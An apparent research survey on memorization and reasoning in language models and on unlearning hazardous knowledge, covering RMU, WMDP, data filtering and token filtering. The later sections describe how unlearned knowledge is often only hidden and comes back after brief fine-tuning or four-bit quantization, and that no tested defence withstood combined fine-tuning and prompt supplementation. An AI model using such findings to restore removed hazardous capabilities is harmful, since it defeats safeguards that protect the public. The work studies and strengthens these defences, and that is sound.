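Counting words makes it possible to search an entire training collection. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, paired phrases from test questions with related phrases from the answers, and counted how often both occurred in the same document of the Pile. For a question phrase $a$ and an answer phrase $b$, they estimated:

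$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a, b)}{C(a)}$$

where $C$ is the number of occurrences. If 1,000 documents contain "capital of France" and 600 of them also contain "Paris", the estimate is 0.6. They then measured how closely the ranking of these estimates matched the ranking of the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the answer phrases.

The match was closest for TriviaQA, with a correlation above 0.35 in the best setting, and grew closer in larger models. It was weaker for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and weakened further as the models grew. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K, the school word problems. They conclude that models depend more on memorization for factual questions and more on generalization for reasoning.

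The paper's evidence on GSM8K is weak because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. A lack of correlation reveals little about how a model reasons if it rarely solves the problems. The paper also defines generalization as the opposite of this correlation, so random errors would count as generalization too.

The larger models generally did better on all four tasks as the number of matching phrase pairs increased. They could have memorized answers, but they could also have learned a template or a procedure, since more text about a type of problem provides more examples to learn from.

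### Changing familiar problems

A model may do well on a public test because its training data included the questions, a problem known as benchmark contamination. Developers can search the data for word sequences from the test, but Ruis and colleagues cite work showing that such searches can miss rephrased questions, which can still affect scores. Another approach is to change the questions and see whether accuracy falls.

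Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant remark. The table gives the percentage of questions that five of their 25 models answered correctly:

| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
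| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in a question usually lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. Some entries in their full results are probably copying errors, because several base models have exactly the same scores on the altered questions as their fine-tuned versions, even where their scores on the original questions differ.

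Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with new names and numbers on 20 of the open models. They accounted for differences in difficulty between questions, which all 50 versions of a question share. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The altered questions also tended to contain larger numbers, and when the researchers accounted for this too, the change remained significant in four of the eight.

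The remaining losses seemed to have different causes. When Długosz and colleagues had the models write short programs to do the arithmetic, Phi-2's loss disappeared, which suggests that it had trouble calculating with larger numbers. Gemma 2B, a smaller model, did better when it had to list the given quantities under a heading, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral were the only models for which they found no explanation other than learned patterns. However, a test with 100 original questions can easily miss a real loss of a few percentage points, so a statistically insignificant result does not show that a model had memorized nothing.

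Even a real loss does not mean that the model has no general method. Suppose a model has a method that solves a share $g$ of all problems, and has also memorized the answers to a share $m$ of the original questions. If the altered questions are equally hard, and memorization is unrelated to which questions the method can solve, then:

$$\text{original score} = m + (1-m)g, \qquad \text{altered score} = g, \qquad \text{drop} = m(1-g)$$

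If Mathstral can solve 74% of the problems without stored answers, having memorized about 23 of the 100 originals would be enough to explain its drop from 80% to 74%. The size of such a drop does not measure how much a model reasons. A model that had memorized every original but could solve 95% of new versions would lose five points, while one that had memorized a tenth of the originals and had no method for solving the rest would lose ten.

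The score on the altered questions is evidence against stored solutions, but templates could still produce it. The questions with an irrelevant remark are a better test for templates. In one version of the kiwi problem, five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted them and answered 185. Its arithmetic was correct, but it treated the remark as an instruction to subtract, as it might if similar remarks in its training data usually called for subtraction. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the remark generally did not fix the problem.

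These tests cover models from 2024 or earlier. Even among those, o1-preview did about as well with two extra conditions as without them, which it could not have done by following a fixed template. Writing out the steps may also make a model less dependent on familiar wording. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang and colleagues replaced the right option with "none of the above" and found that step-by-step answers reduced the drop in accuracy on mathematics questions for models such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3, although Llama 3.1's accuracy still fell a great deal.

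### Memorizing puzzles while learning to solve them

Researchers rarely know which questions from a public test a model has seen. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by generating their own puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". Bob must be lying, because if both were knights, Ann's statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", he is the knight and Ann is the knave. A model that had memorized the first puzzle would probably get the second one wrong.

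Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on such puzzles, then changed one statement or part of a statement. They defined a memorization score as:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of solved puzzles still solved after the change})$$

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but only 54 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. On puzzles with eight people, scores reached about 0.5, so the models had memorized many of their training puzzles.

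The models also learned to solve new puzzles. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before training. After training on 10,000 of them with answers but no explanations, it solved 52% of new ones, whereas guessing would solve about one in 256. There are around $10^{24}$ eight-person puzzles, so the model could not have stored more than a tiny fraction of them.

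Memorization and generalization increased together. As Llama trained for longer, its memorization score rose because it solved more puzzles overall, even though it failed a smaller share of those puzzles after they were changed. For example, if a model solves 40 of 100 puzzles and fails 24 of those 40 after a change, its score is 0.24. If it later solves 90 and fails 36 of them after a change, its score rises to 0.36, although its failure rate has fallen from 60% to 40%.

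The models could apply what they had learned to new arrangements of statements, but not to a change in the definitions. When Xie and colleagues changed the puzzles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero, apparently because the models kept using the usual meanings of the words.

Training on wrong answers gave mixed results. Llama improved even when every training answer misidentified at least one person, perhaps because it learned from the identities that were correct. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers for five-person puzzles were wrong, but it improved when at most half were wrong.

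Models cannot have recited the proofs found with AI in 2026 for open problems, because nobody had written them before. But a new proof can combine many known theorems and techniques, so it does not show how much a model recalled or whether recall and reasoning used different weights. Answering those questions requires evidence from inside the model.

### A direction between reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations that reasoning and factual questions produce. They had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question in MMLU-Pro requires, from 0 to 1, and added questions from other tests, including GSM8K and PopQA. They then took the activation at the last token of each question and subtracted the average for the factual group from the average for the reasoning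 group:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}$$

The vector $r$ points from the typical factual question to the typical reasoning question. A question's position along this direction correlated with GPT-4o's rating at 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming problems, which plausibly need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle. Some correlation was to be expected because Hong and colleagues calculated the direction from questions they had sorted by the same ratings.

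They also changed the activations while the models were answering, by adding a multiple of $r$:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the activation towards reasoning, and a negative one moves it towards recall. The researchers used positive values for reasoning questions and negative values for factual ones, and tuned the strength on separate questions. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 49.0% to 53.1%. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro rose from 29.2% to 44.7%, but many other gains were only one or two points.

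Moving the activations towards recall reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a small push even raised it slightly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could answer some of its questions from memory. Długosz and colleagues' result provides another possible explanation, since the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger and the calculations may be easier to disrupt. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

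The direction may also reflect something other than reasoning. Reasoning questions contain more numbers and calculations than questions about capitals or authors, and any such difference can contribute to $r$. Hong and colleagues found the same separation across subjects, languages and question formats, so no single format explains it. But they measured activations at the end of the question, and *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* found that a different internal measurement at that position was sensitive to the last few words.

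Even a direction that reliably shifts a model between reasoning and recall would not show that the two use separate weights, because the direction is a pattern in the activations, and the same weights could produce different patterns for different questions. The experiments are therefore better evidence that tasks lie on a spectrum than that different weights serve different parts of it. Hong and colleagues tested models with seven to nine billion weights, mostly on questions with short answers.

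### Memorized errors built on correct calculations

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether memorization and reasoning share mechanisms. They trained small transformers from scratch on tasks in which 5% of the training answers were wrong. A model could reproduce those answers only by memorizing them, because following the task's rule would give the correct answer instead.

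In one task, the models added four-digit numbers. Du and colleagues gave some of the sums false answers, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit (5 in this example) for almost all of these sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. From about step 5,000, it began to give the false answers instead. By the end, it had memorized nearly all the false answers and still added unseen numbers almost perfectly. In grokking, memorization comes first, so the order depends on the task and the training.

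After the model learned false answers to sums, it still did much of the correct calculation and then changed the result. Du and colleagues applied the model's final output step to its intermediate activations. At layer 2, this gave the correct first digit for about half of the sums with false answers and the false digit for about a tenth. At layer 3, it gave the false digit almost every time.

For example, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, whose correct answer is 7564, the neuron's activation on that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its response to other problems stayed much the same. Du and colleagues call such exceptions outlier heuristics, after the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in larger models.

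When Du and colleagues replaced the activations in the upper MLP layers with those from before the model memorized the false answers, it largely stopped giving those answers, and its accuracy on new sums was unaffected. In this small model, they could therefore suppress the memorized exceptions without damaging the method it used for other sums.

The other task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text stated that Drew was Adam's mentor and had a crush on Helen. To answer a new question of this kind, a model has to identify the mentor (Drew in this example) as an intermediate step. It could in principle reproduce a memorized false answer by linking the whole question directly to a name, without identifying the mentor.

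The memorized false answers still depended partly on the intermediate step. Du and colleagues found the directions in the activations that identified the intermediate person and removed them. This greatly reduced the probability of correct answers to new questions, and it reduced the probability of memorized false answers by a smaller but still substantial amount. The components needed for the two kinds of answer also overlapped heavily, but that is weak evidence on its own, because both kinds require the model to read the same sort of question.

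Disabling attention heads in this task also harmed new answers more than memorized ones. The memorized answers drew on several parts of the question and on intermediate results, which makes them harder to erase by disabling a single component, even though they partly depend on the reasoning mechanism.

These experiments could explain why an image classifier that had memorized false labels often gave the true ones after Merullo and colleagues edited it. We would expect this if the classifier had been computing the true labels all along. In both cases, a general rule contradicts the memorized error, so removing the error lets the rule determine the output. But if a specific true fact is removed, such as Adam's mentor, the model has no rule from which to work it out. Removing the fact can also break a chain of reasoning that needs it as a step.

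## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. Training a new model without the relevant text is the alternative, but it costs too much to repeat for every problem found later. Du and colleagues could suppress memorized false answers without harming answers to new questions because the model had also learned a rule that gave the right answers. Hazardous knowledge, by contrast, is mostly true, and a model also uses much of it for harmless purposes.

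Like BalancedSubnet, most unlearning methods use a forget set, which covers the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents everything the model should keep. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model should also fail on paraphrases of the forget set and that unlearning should take less compute than retraining.

A model that loses more of the target knowledge usually loses more of everything else. Suppose one method raises the loss by 0.4 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set, while another raises it by 0.8 and 0.1. We can't tell which is better until we run both to the same level of forgetting and compare how much the retain-set loss rises.

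### Two unlearning objectives

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, while a second term keeps it low on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. The forget term has no natural stopping point. When the probability of a token falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, its loss rises from 2.3 to 9.2, and it can keep rising long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Continuing to train past that point can damage other abilities, so researchers often stop early or give less weight to tokens that already have a low probability.

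Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations inside the model. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, though their first version went by another name and chose its directions differently. In the form that Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write out, the objective is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \sum_t \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \sum_t \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

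Here $h(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in one chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ is the activation in the original model. The first term pushes activations on the forget set towards a random direction $u$, scaled by $c$, so later layers receive a signal that has little to do with the text. The second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. Li and colleagues found that they only needed to change the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it.

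Neither objective requires changing the weights that store a fact. A model could satisfy RMU by detecting text about a hazardous topic and overwriting the signal in a middle layer, even if the facts remained in other layers.

### What the usual benchmarks measure

Li and colleagues also built the most common test of whether unlearning has worked. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) originally contained 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would be a risk, so the questions cover neighbouring or preliminary knowledge. To check that this was a reasonable substitute, they tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

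MMLU, the collection of exam questions across many subjects, measures the knowledge the model has kept. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning with the first version of RMU. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, unlearned | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
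| Yi 34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B, unlearned | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Zephyr kept about 11% of its above-chance accuracy in biosecurity and 96% on MMLU. The MMLU average obscures sharp drops in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. Accuracy held up in college biology and computer science.

The choice of retain set may be partly responsible. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text because RMU worked less well when the retain set resembled the forget set and could reteach some of the same knowledge. The training therefore included nothing to make the model keep introductory virology. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses Wikipedia text as its retain set, with WMDP and MMLU as its tests. Unlearning can also affect answers to harmless questions that share vocabulary with the forget set. According to the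 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a model may learn to treat words from the forget set as triggers and give worse answers whenever they appear.

RMU does not transfer easily to other models. Atil and colleagues measured forgetting and retention with a single score. They corrected WMDP and MMLU accuracy for guessing, then multiplied the share of WMDP questions the model could not answer by its corrected MMLU accuracy. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral 7B, but by no more than 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The best value of $\alpha$ varied a lot between models, so better settings might have helped.

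Even a WMDP score of 25% would show only that the model no longer picks the right option more often than chance, not that the knowledge is gone. In two test cases, the unlearned Yi model responded to hazardous prompts with gibberish, and a model whose processing breaks down on a topic will fail the questions even if its weights still contain the knowledge. Models also seem to use partly separate components for different question formats, so failure on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that a model would fail when asked in other ways.

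Unlearning can also change a model's open-ended responses far more than its multiple-choice accuracy. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cut a small Qwen model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91%, but accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper acknowledges that the model had mainly learned to refuse, so it could still recognize the right answer among a few candidates.

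### Hiding and deleting

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of deletion. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949, and a model that learned that date instead. If unlearning really deletes the date, the weights that remain should be no different in any predictable way in the two worlds. In symbols:

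$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ is the original weights, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition suits only facts that a model could not work out from other knowledge. It does not suit the fact that the organization is less than a million years old, for example, because a model could infer that without having memorized it.

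Looking at a model's activations is not enough to tell whether knowledge has been deleted. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the right answers from the activations of models unlearned with RMU. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that RMU does more than mask knowledge. But Deeb and Roger point out that weights can hold information that no longer appears in the activations.

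Deeb and Roger gave models that had undergone unlearning a little further training, then tested them on facts that this training did not contain and could not help them infer. Correct answers therefore had to come from knowledge still in the weights. They tested three unlearning methods, RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, with settings that reduced accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. For facts learned in the original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same further training.

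The recovery looks somewhat less complete after correcting for guessing. If the original model scored 65% on questions with four options, 88% of that would be about 57%, or 80% of its accuracy above chance. Even so, most of the knowledge had only been hidden. The knowledge could often still be recovered when the methods were run without the retain term, which left them free to damage the rest of the model. The need to protect other abilities therefore cannot fully explain why deletion failed.

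Deeb and Roger checked the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts, because they had kept the layers that learned them fixed during unlearning. Accuracy on those facts was 35% after unlearning and returned to 83% with further training, so the test can detect hidden knowledge. A negative result is harder to interpret, because a method might hide each fact in a different way, so that further training could not recover them all at once.

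Recently added facts were much easier to delete. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then applied the same methods. RMU still mostly hid the birthdays rather than deleting them, but after each of the other two methods, accuracy recovered to less than 35% of the original model's level. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31%, so little or nothing had survived. Many unlearning studies plant facts by fine-tuning, so they may make deletion look easier than it would be for knowledge acquired in the original training.

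Further training can also restore removed knowledge in newer models. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026), gradient ascent lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 64.8% to 38.9%. Brief further training raised it to 61.0%, restoring the margin above chance to about 90% of its original size. The paper's more selective method slowed the recovery, but by the end of the test accuracy had still reached 58.4%, compared with 64.5% for the model treated with gradient ascent.

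These figures could include some relearning, because the further training used material on the same subject. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) helps to separate relearning from the recovery of knowledge that was never removed. It gave the same further training to unlearned models and to a model trained only on the retain set. The retain-only model continued to reproduce little of the forget set, whereas the forgotten content rebounded in a model unlearned with RMU and an ordinary optimizer. A model unlearned with one combination of objective and optimizer stayed close to the retain-only model throughout. Durable forgetting seems possible in some settings, though this comparison requires a forget set small enough that researchers can train a model without it.

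### Why hidden knowledge comes back

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) looked for directions in the weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these directions and mostly suppressed them while the model ran. Removing the directions removed the associated knowledge.

Ordinary compression can also bring some of the knowledge back. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, compressed unlearned models to four bits per weight, a common step before release that stores each weight as one of 16 values. In models unlearned with gradient-based methods, compression raised accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions by a few percentage points. They attribute this to rounding. Across the methods they examined, unlearning changed a weight on average by an amount between 47 and 828 times smaller than the gap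 between neighbouring values, so most of the changed weights rounded to the same value as they would have before unlearning. Some weights lie close enough to a boundary to round differently, which may be why the recovery was only partial.

Sharp curvature in the loss may also make unlearning easier to reverse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes work in which a common unlearning method left the model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights could undo the unlearning.

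### Locating knowledge before removing it

If current methods change the wrong weights, one remedy is to find the right ones first. Hase and colleagues had already found that causal tracing does not show where an edit to a fact will work best. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether finding where a model stores knowledge helps to remove it, using 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

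They first compared three published methods for choosing which MLP value vectors to change with choosing the same number of vectors at random. Random choice gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention in both models. For OLMo-2 7B, it scored 0.582 on their measure, and the three methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

The published methods might have targeted the wrong parts of the model, so Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go. They trained a model on the retain set with all its weights free to change, then on the forget set with only a random 10% of the value vectors free to change. Finally, they unlearned the forget set by changing either those vectors or a different 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, changing the correct vectors gave no significant advantage. In one typical comparison, the scores were 0.639 for the correct vectors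 and 0.638 for the others.

Boglioni and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They planted the personal details of 1,200 invented people in OLMo models with one billion and seven billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5%, drawn from most of the model's weights. Ordinary text in the same training could change every weight. They then applied existing unlearning methods to three of the groups and measured how well the size and direction of each weight's change predicted whether that weight was in the assigned set. A score of 0.5 means no better than chance.

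The most effective existing method scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model. It suppressed the addresses well, but its changes were spread almost indiscriminately over the weights. Boglioni and colleagues compared it with gradient ascent restricted to the correct weights, which scored 0.915, as expected from its design. After further training, fewer of the forgotten email addresses resurfaced with this restricted version than with any other method, but for phone numbers and driver's licences the best existing method did equally well at preventing this.

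The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues measured how well their models forgot and retained knowledge, but did not test whether the forgotten knowledge came back. Weights almost anywhere in a model may be able to counteract a stored answer. If so, location would matter little until something disturbs the counteracting weights. The experiments also differ in how much the planted knowledge overlapped with the model's other knowledge. Lee and colleagues' retain set had already shaped the vectors that later stored the forget set, whereas Boglioni and colleagues kept the planted details they wanted to retain in different weights from those they wanted to remove. Knowing where knowledge is stored should help more when little else depends on that location.

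Neither experiment shows that knowledge from ordinary training has a definite location. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied facts that models had learned in the usual way, including which sport an athlete plays. They changed only the MLP layers that add this information to the model's representation of the athlete's name. These changes held up better on multiple-choice questions and after further training than changes to components chosen by causal tracing. The latter were often no better than changing the whole model. This fits the account of recall in which early layers look up facts about a subject and later ones extract the answer. Causal tracing can select components that affect the output, but changing them can leave the lookup intact.

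*CLUE* (2025) also reports that selecting neurons before fine-tuning preserves general ability better than fine-tuning without selection. The benefit could come from choosing the right neurons or just from changing fewer of them, so Lee and colleagues used random selections of equal size as a control. Sadhu and colleagues also included a random control, and found that their chosen components changed more in function than random ones did. But they measured the change with the same attribution technique they had used to choose the components, so part of the difference comes from how it was measured.

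### Testing entanglement directly

Where the unwanted knowledge is stored matters less if it shares representations with the knowledge to keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether such entanglement makes unlearning more harmful. It varied the model and kept the data and unlearning method fixed, whereas earlier studies had varied the data or the method.

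Wybitul and colleagues trained six models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were the adjacent topics, and everything else was the retain set. The researchers used selective gradient masking, a training method that steers what a model learns from biology articles into a small, designated set of weights. They trained one model without it and applied it to the other five for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They did not delete the designated weights afterwards, because they wanted to test ordinary unlearning methods on models that separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees.

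To check the separation, they averaged each article's activations in the final layer and measured how far the biology articles lay from the others. The distance grew with more masking on all three measures they used. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models fell into a more entangled group and a more separated one. The adjacent topics also moved away from the retain set, but three to four times less than biology did. This may be because some of these articles contain biology but aren't labeled as biology.

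Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Two were RMU and a form of gradient ascent that multiplies each token's loss by $p^{0.1}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that token. The multiplier is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.50 for one with probability 0.001, so the method concentrates on what the model knows best. The third, weight divergence regularization, does not use the forget set. It trains on the retain set and rewards the model for moving its weights away from their original values $\theta_0$:

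$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

Knowledge that the retain set does not reinforce should fade as the $n$ weights move.

The models had different losses to begin with, so Wybitul and colleagues measured each one against its own starting point. They ran four to six settings of each method, five times each, and compared the damage at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. That is a rise of about 49% in perplexity. The table shows how much more the loss rose on other text in the fully entangled model than in the most separated ones:

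| Unlearning method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times greater | About 4 times greater |
| RMU | About 4 times greater | No clear order |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times greater | Slightly greater |

Gradient ascent gave the clearest result, because the models fell into the same two groups as in the measurements of separation. For weight divergence, the average damage followed the expected order, but the error ranges overlapped. RMU did so little damage to the retain set in any model that a fourfold difference may not matter much in practice, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the more separated ones.

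This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes some of the damage in unlearning, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Selective gradient masking also concentrates biology knowledge in particular weights, so the separated models differ in where knowledge is stored as well as in how much it overlaps. Masked training included some non-biology text with the biology weights switched off, which could make the models less sensitive to damage to those weights regardless of how their representations changed. The models may also have started with different amounts of biology knowledge, so the same rise in loss might not mean quite the same amount of forgetting.

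Only one model was trained at each level of masking. Only the unlearning was repeated five times, so the repetitions do not show how much two models trained in the same way would differ. Agreement across three methods makes a chance result less likely. The experiment measured only collateral damage and did not test whether the biology knowledge would return after further training.

### Why the curvature edit cannot target a subject

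The curvature edit suppresses stored details and largely spares logic, but it does not target particular knowledge for unlearning. Merullo and colleagues remove the directions that the average loss depends on least. They use no forget set, and their calculation does not identify what information a direction carries.

If this edit were used to remove hazardous knowledge, dangerous facts that many web pages discuss would probably survive, as common facts about countries did, and so would laboratory methods that ordinary biology also relies on. The edit would also damage rare facts in every subject, including harmless ones such as the names of chief executives. It affects passages that nobody singled out, which is useful for reducing recitation in general but a drawback when the aim is to remove one body of knowledge and keep the rest.

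A stronger edit would not solve this, because a hazardous detail and a harmless one can be equally rare. Estimating the curvature from biology text alone would not solve it either, because many of the directions ranked as most used for biology would also serve other subjects.

Knowing how widely a model uses its weights can still help once a forget set has identified the target. Sadhu and colleagues choose components by their effect on answers to the forget set, then freeze the 1% of weights in those components that matter most for the retain set, according to a simplified Fisher matrix. *RepSelect* (Sondej, 2026) calculates each update from the forget set and removes the update's dominant directions, which tend to be shared with other knowledge. After further training, the drop in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with five common methods.

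## Keeping hazardous knowledge apart during training

Unlearning must remove knowledge from weights that other abilities may already use. A developer who knows in advance which subjects are hazardous can instead use data filtering, which leaves text on those subjects out of the training data. Another option is gradient routing, which keeps the text but controls which weights learn from it, so that the developer can delete those weights later.

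### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the training data for some of the models, aiming to keep out the knowledge that WMDP's biosecurity questions test. They first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. They then used a small classifier to choose which of the others to drop. The filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

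A stronger version skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% in the set used for the last 50 billion tokens. The weaker version uses the classifier only on that last set, where it dropped 5.0% of the documents.

Filtering reduced the target knowledge about as much as the best methods applied after training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted further training on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. However, O'Brien and colleagues had trained the unfiltered model only until it answered half of the WMDP questions correctly, when guessing would give a quarter. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a model from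 acquiring a modest amount of knowledge, but a stronger model might learn more from whatever the filter misses.

The filter also discards a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

A filtered model can still use harmful information that appears in its prompt, for example from a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this risk with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information in the prompt.

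### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter must keep or drop a whole web page, even if the page is about farming and only one sentence mentions a virus. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead remove only the tokens about the unwanted subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Medicine stood in for hazardous knowledge because models of this size know too little about real hazards to test.

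Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often describe in words. They found 600 features in an existing model that respond to medical content, and labelled a token medical if at least two of them responded strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this procedure on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier.

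They tested two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

In models with 521 million weights, they varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The 7,000 figure appears to be extrapolated, because model size and training data each grew about thirtyfold from their smallest model to their largest, so the largest should need only about 870 times as much compute.

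The largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered accuracy slightly in biology and did not noticeably affect other sciences or the humanities. On open-ended health questions, the filtering made the model's answers about ten times less correct, or up to twenty times according to a figure caption. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

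To test durability, Rathi and Radford trained each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model. The largest models needed 13 times as many tokens to reach this point after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, using different models, text and unlearning methods.

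Filtering is sensitive to labelling mistakes. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, and the larger models could still learn much of the harmless material from the remaining text. But aggressive filtering reduced the general performance of models of every size.

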